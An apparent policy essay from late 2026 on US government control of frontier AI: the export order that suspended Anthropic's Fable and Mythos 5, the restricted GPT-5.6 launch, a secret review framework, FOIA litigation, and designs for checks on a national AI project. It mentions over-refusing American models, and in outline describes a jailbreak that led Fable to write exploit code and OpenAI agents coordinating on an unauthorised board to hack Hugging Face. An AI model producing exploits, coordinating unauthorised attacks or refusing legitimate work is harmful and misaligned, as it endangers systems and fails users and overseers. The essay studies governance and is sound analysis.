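Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

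The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

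The government did not publish its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government had most likely sent an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public comment. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

Export law might apply to the model's weights, its answers or its use from abroad. The weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Some answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks, but that would justify banning all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was in dispute. Any use of the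 model from abroad might also count as an export, but in January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to such remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

### Two accounts of the same week

David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

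In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness". The official claimed Anthropic had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said that officials had first called to ask for Fable's removal within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

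The two sides also disagreed about what the jailbreak could do. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic said the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Its staff gave the same task to other models, and every one they tried, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

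An independent expert with the Amazon report and a few public models could probably have settled this in days. But the government did not disclose its evidence when it acted, and Amazon said it did not share the details of such discussions. Anthropic ran tests, but it had an interest in the results. Still, the government lifted the controls after Anthropic had blocked the reported technique, which would have been a weak remedy if Fable had given its users a cyber weapon.

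In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, acknowledged to a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally examine applications for export licences, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter did not need their agreement. He also said his bureau had relied on another part of the Commerce Department to assess the models. The Commerce Department alone could therefore take a commercial product away from users around the world.

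### The price of getting the models back

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the authorisation letter, which listed the approved organisations in an annex. The government did not publish their names or explain how it chose them. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

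By then Anthropic had trained and added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, a large amount of computing power, and a look at its cyber threat reports before publication. Some of this continued work the company was already doing. Lutnick said the two weeks of joint work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), a phrase that could describe a narrow repair or a much broader demand.

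In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), five Democratic senators asked what law lets officials require changes to a model when the alternative is an export ban, and how the government records such demands. These questions matter because a company whose best product is off the market is in no position to refuse. In this case officials influenced the design of the safeguards as well as the release date. The published commitments concern cybersecurity, but officials could use the same method for other subjects.

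### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing its next model with the administration since before the Anthropic shutdown, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to stagger the launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners on 26 June. The company had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected such severe restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

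OpenAI gave its staff and the public different descriptions of the arrangement. In a memo to employees, Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's public statement said only that the company had told the government which partners were participating. The difference matters because only the memo describes officials deciding who gets access.

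GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Outsiders cannot easily judge how voluntary it was. The talks began before the Anthropic shutdown, but OpenAI accepted the final terms while its main competitor's best models were still under export controls.

### A rulebook for companies only

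On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework required by the June order was complete. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and many people had expected to read the framework. The official said the administration would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. On 4 August officials reviewed the document with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

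Some of the contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, described a framework for closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps) that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national-security risk". Companies would keep a model in a high-security environment during the review, log all access to it, and limit its use by their own employees.

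The last of these rules could be valuable, because a model can do harm while only its developer is using it, as the Hugging Face hack showed. But outsiders can't tell how strict the rule is, whether companies follow it, or what happens after the 30 days.

The framework apparently left out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their developers would face fewer obstacles, but some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in August that the administration was considering adding open models. Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, thought there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but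 "no good reason to hide how the program works".

Chilson's distinction is sound. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn from them which attacks worry American officials. Neither danger arises from publishing who reviews a model, how long the review may take or how a company can appeal.

Opposition to the secrecy crossed party lines. In September, 28 organisations, from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework. Their main economic worry was that rules known only to the largest companies would help those companies entrench their position.

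The government may also be publishing less than it used to. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal unit that tests AI models, had published reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Senator Budd, a Republican, responded in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) to reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. He supported a larger role for the NSA but asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible, because other researchers build on it.

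### Thirty records, all withheld

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the terms for taking part, the participants' names and the legal authority for the scheme, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. The two sides reached an agreement about the request later in September.

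On 30 October the government withheld in full all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. It did have to supply a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026).

| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
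| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The claim under Exemption 1, for classified information, is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The remark may have been careless, or someone may have classified the framework later. The government wrote in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which does not match the standard for any of the three classification levels.

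The claim under Exemption 5, which covers internal advice and drafts, also looks doubtful for the framework, because officials had called it complete and had gone through it with private companies. The government has a better argument for withholding the partners' names. It says the names come from customer lists that AI companies submitted in confidence, and Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information. A judge might still ask why the government could not release the selection criteria or the number of partners.

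Protect Democracy asked what law permits the scheme, and the government identified only one relevant record, a draft from nine days before Trump signed the order. If officials later wrote a fuller legal justification, it does not appear in the index.

### What the lawsuit revealed anyway

The index shows that disclosure law still works in part. The public learned from it that the framework exists and is seven pages long, and that officials had sent 28 messages about trusted partners in 12 weeks. The first message dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore approving recipients before they had finished the rules for approving them. This also supports Altman's private description of the GPT-5.6 release over OpenAI's milder public one.

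Anyone who wants more information may have to wait a long time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of information requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. At that speed, an answer about the limited release of GPT-5.6 would have arrived five months after the model went on general sale. Military use of AI is no easier to investigate. In September a nonprofit newsroom sued the Defense Department for refusing to disclose how senior officers use generative AI, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026).

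Protect Democracy compares this with what happened after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They reconstructed how roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Outside researchers could therefore study how the safeguards had failed, but they could not find out whether the government's review tests for the same problem.

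Congress knew little more. In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which AI companies and other businesses report software flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House named no participants and published no terms. The companies apparently rely on a 2015 law that shields them from liability for sharing such information, and that protection was due to lapse on 30 September. An official admitted that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate voted to extend the law until 11 December, so senators, like McMahon's colleagues in 1949, were supporting a programme without knowing its basic terms.

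### The Pentagon's designation and two courts

The government's other dispute with Anthropic did reach the courts. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After the February breakdown, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation for suppliers considered a danger to government systems. Chatham House notes that no American company had received it before. Even so, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against foreign adversaries.

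The Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August a federal court in California held that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

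The appeals court's reasoning could apply to any developer that runs a model on its own servers or supplies updates to it, because such a developer can influence how the model behaves. The same ability lets a company enforce the limits in its contract. If courts accept this ability as a reason to exclude a supplier, the government can favour companies that hand over their models and give up any say in how officials use them.

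Under the California decision, by contrast, officials may not use a procurement label to punish a company for criticising them. A company can therefore probably still defend its right to speak, but it may lose government business for keeping the technical means to enforce a refusal.

### Licensing, caution or improvisation?

Critics from different political camps say the new arrangements amount to a licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called them a "de facto licensing regime", and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reached the same conclusion. The scheme is legally voluntary, but the best evidence that it works as licensing in practice is Kessler's testimony in July. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies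 now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the path set out in the June order.

The comparison with licensing makes the framework look more transparent and easier to challenge than it is. Someone who applies for a licence to run a power station can read the requirements, learn the reasons for a refusal and appeal. AI companies may know the framework's rules, but a smaller developer that was not briefed may not, and there is no published route of appeal.

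Supporters of the government can reply that the danger was real, as the Hugging Face hack and the cryptography findings of December later showed. An agency that waited for Congress to pass a law might have acted too late. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The two sides therefore agree that the government should have this power but disagree about how officials should use it.

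These later events justify careful testing more than the letter of 12 June. The government based that letter on a specific claim about Fable that the evidence available outside the government mostly contradicts. A ban on foreign users was also poorly suited to the problem, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The ban makes more sense as a way to force Anthropic to withdraw the model, which officials had already asked it to do.

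Chatham House describes a shift towards "ad hoc government control", which fits the events of June. Within a month the White House disclaimed licensing, shut down two models, approved customers for a third and reversed most of its action against the first two. The senators argued that such unpredictability would drive customers to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the Anthropic shutdown, and that the company hacked by OpenAI's models had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American ones refused too many of its requests. The second example is better evidence of overcautious safeguards than of the effects of export controls, although pressure from officials gives companies a reason to make their safeguards stricter still.

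US policy looks less improvised by the autumn. By September officials had a written framework, dealt regularly with several companies and had been approving partners for three months. The NSA was also reviewing unreleased models. The emergency response had become routine but had stayed secret. For the leading closed models, the process now seems to amount to licensing in effect, though not in legal form.

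### Who can decide, and who can check

The executive branch gained influence mainly over the release of models. It can learn about a model before the public does, help choose the first customers, and threaten a company that will not cooperate. It also gained some influence over safeguards. Within the executive branch, authority moved towards two bodies that answer to the president: the NSA, which sets the threshold, and the Commerce Department, which can send a letter without other departments' consent.

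The companies still decide what to train, how to price it and which goals to give their models. They can also complain in public, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did. They were free to refuse government demands too, but did so much less. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court but complied with the export order the same day and negotiated. A lawsuit might have taken months, and a frontier model can lose its lead in that time. Because the dispute ended without a ruling on whether access to a model counts as an export, the government can make the same claim again.

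Congress still controls spending and can still pass a proper licensing law, which Amodei and several legislators want. So far it has mostly asked questions. Courts have shown that they can rule against the government when a company sues, but they cannot review a quiet request that a company accepts.

A government that owned a laboratory could also direct its research, and no competitor would be free to release a similar model. In 2026 there were still several leading companies, and some of what they learned about their models' failures reached the public. Without ownership, the government had only partial control, but it could still decide who could use the most capable new models and when.

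The public knows least about the choice of trusted partners. Suppose two cybersecurity companies compete for a hospital's business, and one gets a powerful new model six weeks before the other. That company can find flaws in the hospital's systems that its competitor will miss. Officials might have chosen it because it protects many hospitals, or because its owners support the president. The competitor may not know that officials made a choice, and the hospital cannot find out which explanation is true.

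## Can a government programme be given checks that hold?

In a Forethought essay, Davidson and Hadshar asked what would stop a single western AI project from ignoring its checks once it had become very powerful. The same question applies to any government AI programme. When Truman obeyed the Supreme Court and gave back the steel mills in 1952, no president could govern without the cooperation of the courts, Congress and the army. A president with far better AI than anyone else might need that cooperation less. A check is more likely to last if someone outside the programme already controls something the programme needs, such as money, chips or skilled labour, than if the check depends on officials keeping a promise.

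### Limiting what a single project may do

The essay sketches a project that would do only pre-training and safety testing. The project would then have to share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies. Those companies would fine-tune the models (train them further for particular uses) and compete to sell the results. A hospital that disliked one company's medical assistant could buy another's.

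The law could also stop the project from making money, buying advertisements, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. The ban on making money may be the most useful of these, because the project would have to keep asking Congress for its budget.

This design would spread profits and consumer choice more widely than control. The project would still have the best model to itself. A secret loyalty trained into the original model might also survive the companies' fine-tuning and reach all their customers.

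Davidson and Hadshar also suggested that a leader that still had competitors sell cheap access to models just behind its best, and sell weights trained with a tenth of its effective computing power. A government could adapt both measures to a single project by licensing companies to receive the models. Access would run through the project's own computers, so the project could quickly cut off every customer. A company that had bought weights could keep running its copy even if the project stopped selling them. The company would fall behind over time, but it would still have a capable model to study, improve and use to defend itself.

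This example uses invented figures to show how far behind buyers of the weights would be. Suppose the project's best model took 10²⁸ units of effective computing to train, so the project had to sell the weights of models that took up to 10²⁷. If effective computing grew tenfold every year, the buyers would be about a year behind. If AI systems took over the research and effective computing grew tenfold every month, the buyers would be only a month behind, but their models would still have had a tenth as much effective computing as the project's best, and nobody knows how much weaker that would make them.

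The rule would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors could not work out effective computing from the number of chips or the electricity bill without knowing the project's methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. Every sale would give spies another copy to steal, and officials who wanted to end the sales could cite that danger.

### Safety features for a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on interviews with experts to propose seven features meant to reduce the dangers if the United States centralises AGI development. It takes no position on whether the country should do so.

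The most important check is a civilian-led board of technical experts, with binding powers from Congress. The technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board before and after pre-training a model, before using it inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems or data. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

Appointments would work as they do at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three seats. But the Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AI board to have powers closer to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose rules for nuclear power stations are binding.

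Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. To do so, they would contact a designated colleague, whom the project would keep away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. They might have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and the board would decide whether to extend the pause. The president could also order a halt alone. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could abuse this system, but thinks the need for senior approval would limit the damage.

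The technical teams would report to the board, senior officials, and the audit and risk teams. They would report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous capability on a set list. Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which US agencies use to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

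Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a three-person panel from outside their chain of command. They could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case, and they could appeal.

The other features include a team that estimates risk but has no part in managing it, and a group that would develop ways to verify an international agreement. The intelligence office would be separate from the builders, because they might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. The project would also limit how far AI could speed up its research, because if research became 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours checking it.

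These proposals deal with accidents much better than with abuses of power, which Hastings-Woodhouse leaves outside the paper's scope. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe but would have no say in how the government used it. In the Heron example, it could order engineers to fix the missing logs but could not stop officials from hacking the politician's aides. Hastings-Woodhouse explains how the president would appoint board members but not whether the president could dismiss them.

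The paper recommends a plan for responding if people inside the project attempt a coup. The response might involve an emergency shutdown or the army, but that would be little help if the president were leading the coup. Although Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the limit on automated research for safety, it might do more to prevent a coup, because it would keep the project dependent on people who could refuse to continue.

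### An allied project led by Washington

A project backed by several governments might be harder for one president to misuse. The plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* resembles the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads while its allies share the costs and receive aircraft. For the AI project, allies such as Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands would contribute money, scientists, energy and parts of the chip supply chain. The computers would be in the United States, and American agencies would guard them.

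The allies would probably not have votes, because Washington would not accept a deadlock or the risk of being outvoted. It would consult them and then decide. Their main protection would be the ability to leave. They would have some leverage, since a Dutch company makes essential chipmaking machines and a Taiwanese one makes most of the advanced chips.

The paper ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are the author's judgement, and the paper acknowledges that experts disagree about them.

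The main weakness is that an ally's threat to leave loses force once a powerful model exists, because the ally would have to leave without it. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States excluded them from its decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war.

An ally's position would be stronger if it already had a copy of the weights. The plan would let the project send finished models to licensed organisations in each member country, much as a uranium plant sends fuel to power stations, but Washington might refuse to share them for security reasons. The plan's later stages would also make it more serious if the allies failed to restrain Washington. Chipmakers would by then be selling their best chips first to the allied project, and perhaps only to it, so no other developer could match it.

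### A project among middle powers

Other countries could also build a frontier model without the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and computers but not enough of them to compete alone. Abecassis and colleagues worry that countries relying on foreign models could lose access to them. This happened to Anthropic's customers around the world in June 2026, on the US government's orders.

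The partnership's members would pool their computing power and share the cost of preparing expert data. Researchers would work together in a few central laboratories, run by appointed managers under the supervision of member governments. The members have different interests, so any one of them would have difficulty withholding the technology from the rest. A successful partnership would also give the world a strong developer that no American president controlled.

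The plan's main weakness is its dependence on American chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note that it assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of which US companies sell. The US government could therefore slow a project that was meant to provide independence from it.

Scale is another problem. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, nearly 14 times the 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. The European Union plans five sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but American companies will have expanded by then too. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that by 2028 a single leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the computers for it $20.6 billion, though they warn that these projections are unreliable.

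They are more optimistic about recruitment, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Some of the 87 have already moved to American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade them to leave.

### Bostrom's open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AI development to companies and letting people and governments all over the world buy shares in them. There could be one leading company or several. Some shares could carry more votes than others, and any one country's stake might be capped at about 20%. Each company's home government would still regulate it, but would promise not to nationalise it, impose punitive taxes or force out foreign shareholders.

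Bostrom offers several reasons why a government might keep that promise. Property law is old and well understood, and influential people at home and abroad would lose money if the government seized the company. Some of the data centres could be in other countries. A group of countries could also hold digital keys to the data centres, which would run only while enough keyholders kept sending approval. With nine keyholders and four approvals required, any six countries could shut the data centres down by withholding approval. The US government would be very unlikely to accept this for computers that its defence relied on.

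Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer to the rest of the world than American nationalisation. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, owned a national project equally and nobody else had a stake, the coefficient would be 0.96. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares today.

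The difference is small, and the calculation treats money and votes as the same thing. An American with no savings can vote for the politicians who run a national project but has no vote in a company. Bostrom acknowledges that wealthier people would have more influence, and suggests that charities and public funds could buy shares for poorer people.

The model's main weakness is that a government can take control without taking any property. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off its newest models, the company's shareholders kept all their shares. Bostrom accepts that the home government could restrict sales and might need its own representatives inside the company if AI developed too fast for ordinary regulation. His safeguards would make a formal takeover harder, but they would do little against the kind of control the US government used in 2026.

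### Who would see what

All these projects could operate largely in secret. Several checks could open them up, but most would inform officials and not the public.

| Check | Who would see what | What the public would learn | How officials could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds and criteria | Everyone could read the rules, while test questions stayed secret | What triggers a review and how officials choose early users | Make unpublished exceptions |
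| Cleared congressional committees | Members and some staff would see budgets, capabilities and accidents | Edited reports and public hearings | Brief members late, or brief only a few leaders |
| Inspector general | Investigators would see internal records and question staff | Edited reports | Dismiss the inspector or block an investigation |
| Protected whistleblowing | An inspector or committee would see an employee's evidence | Usually nothing, unless the recipient acted | Withdraw the employee's clearance |
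| Outside evaluators | Chosen experts would test the model and read some records | Whatever the evaluators could publish | Limit access or choose friendly evaluators |
| Automatic declassification | Everyone would see records after a fixed time | Most of the facts, but late | Postpone the date |

Publishing the rules is the easiest of these and carries the least risk. A developer or a voter could then notice if officials broke them. But the rules have to be precise. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found that a federal law proposed by OpenAI never defined "severe risk", although several of its main duties depended on the term.

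Congressional committees have more power than the other bodies because Congress controls the money. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also had a legal right to information, but its members did not always use it. A law could make that right harder to neglect by ending a programme's funding unless its head had briefed the committee that year. Since 1976, the Senate's rules have also let it publish classified information over the president's objection if its intelligence committee and then the full Senate vote to do so. Few senators would want to be responsible for releasing a dangerous secret, but they could use the procedure to reveal a broken rule or a hidden accident.

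Inspectors general work inside government agencies but have a legal right to see records and demand documents. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the existing offices understand AI well enough and suggests a special inspector general, like the ones Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. The Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the public can read the reports within 60 days, except for parts that could harm national security.

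The president can dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them. The defense secretary can also stop some investigations on security grounds, but must explain the decision to Congress. Inspectors general are therefore better at finding misconduct by junior officials than at restraining a president.

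Whistleblower law has gaps that matter for AI. It protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, but an engineer who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities may be unable to prove a specific danger until it is too late. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Congress would also need to protect people who use internal dissent channels, because the government's Office of Special Counsel calls their position under current law "untested".

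Outside evaluators can be more independent than a project's own staff, but only if they have enough time and access. OpenAI's proposal would require CAISI, the federal testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan points out that the centre could not block a model, and that a company could release one anyway if the centre missed its deadline. A government could therefore weaken the test just by leaving the centre short of staff.

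Companies would also decide what to cut from their public reports, as long as they cited security or trade secrets. Khan would have them file a complete version with a regulator and let a third party settle disputes about the cuts. A government project could use the same system if the complete version went to a court or a congressional committee rather than to the officials who made the cuts.

Automatic declassification is the only one of these checks that would eventually show the public most of the record, but even the usual limit of 10 years is a long time in AI. A law could set different limits for different kinds of secret. For example, officials might have to publish an accident report after 90 days but could withhold an attack method until people had replaced the vulnerable software.

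Even when a law sets a date for releasing records, presidents may still postpone it. A 1992 law required the government to release its records on the assassination of President Kennedy by October 2017, unless the president certified that a delay was necessary. Trump and Biden both delayed parts of the release, and thousands of files stayed wholly or partly secret until 2025. A deadline would be stronger if only Congress or a judge could extend it.

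### Amodei's proposals for private laboratories

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants binding rules for private companies instead of a government project. In June 2026 he argued that Trump's executive order should go further and make testing mandatory (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he models these rules on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

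An outside body would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. In the accompanying framework, Anthropic (2026) said developers should also continually disclose test results, risks and incidents.

Amodei wanted to limit the government's power to those four dangers and to add "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Two days after he proposed this, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's newest models off the market without giving details of its concern. A law like the one he proposed might have required officials to identify the danger, show the test results and allow a quick appeal.

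Amodei also proposed requiring autonomous weapons, and any AI systems that direct them, to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human officers. The proposal addresses the danger that AI could replace soldiers who would refuse an illegal order. It would work only if someone outside the chain of command could inspect the systems, because anyone able to retrain them could remove the safeguard.

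Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training as well as releases. He opposed a general pause, but his proposal would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The November plan would do more about models that a company keeps for its own use, but it would also give officials more power over companies. Delaying a release reduces a company's sales, whereas stopping it from training its next model may force it out of the competition. The protection against political favouritism that he asked for in June would therefore matter more.

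His rules might not apply to a government project. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial power stations but not most of the government's nuclear weapons plants, which the Energy Department largely regulates itself. If an AI law made a similar exception, nationalising a laboratory would free it from the rules. Congress could prevent this by applying the law to every developer, including federal agencies and their contractors.

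### Sacks's objection

David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He and Amodei had already argued about this in August, when Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's reply that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation leads to capture, while many other people see regulation as a way to restrain companies. Amodei thought both views were too simple.

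Sacks would rely on developers and the courts. He told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He thinks product liability should discipline AI companies, without an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Product liability lets people sue the maker of a product that has harmed them. The European Union's strict version of these rules was due to take effect on 9 December 2026.

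Liability avoids giving officials a veto, which is an advantage for anyone worried about political control of AI. But it works only after the harm has happened, and a company could not pay for a large enough disaster. It would also be much weaker against a government project, because federal law blocks many lawsuits over officials' policy decisions and the government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets.

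Sacks has a better case on who would have to comply. In October he criticised a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and he warned that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many. Rules meant for a few giant companies would therefore apply to models well behind the frontier, and large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. Congress could solve this by raising the threshold and updating it regularly.

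### Bills in Congress

The bill that Sacks criticised was circulating among legislators in October. Two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had released the Great American AI Act in June as a discussion draft, which legislators publish for comment before formally introducing a bill.

The states have moved faster. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and California's is already in force. OpenAI wants Congress to turn these laws into a national standard and then stop states from making their own. Khan warns that Congress could abolish the state rules before the federal tests meant to replace them exist. For a period after that, possibly years, neither set of rules would work.

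Nationalisation could create the same gap even if the state laws stayed the same. States generally cannot regulate the federal government, so a laboratory that became part of a federal agency could stop publishing the reports that California now requires. To keep the reports public, Congress would have to require publication in the law that created the project.
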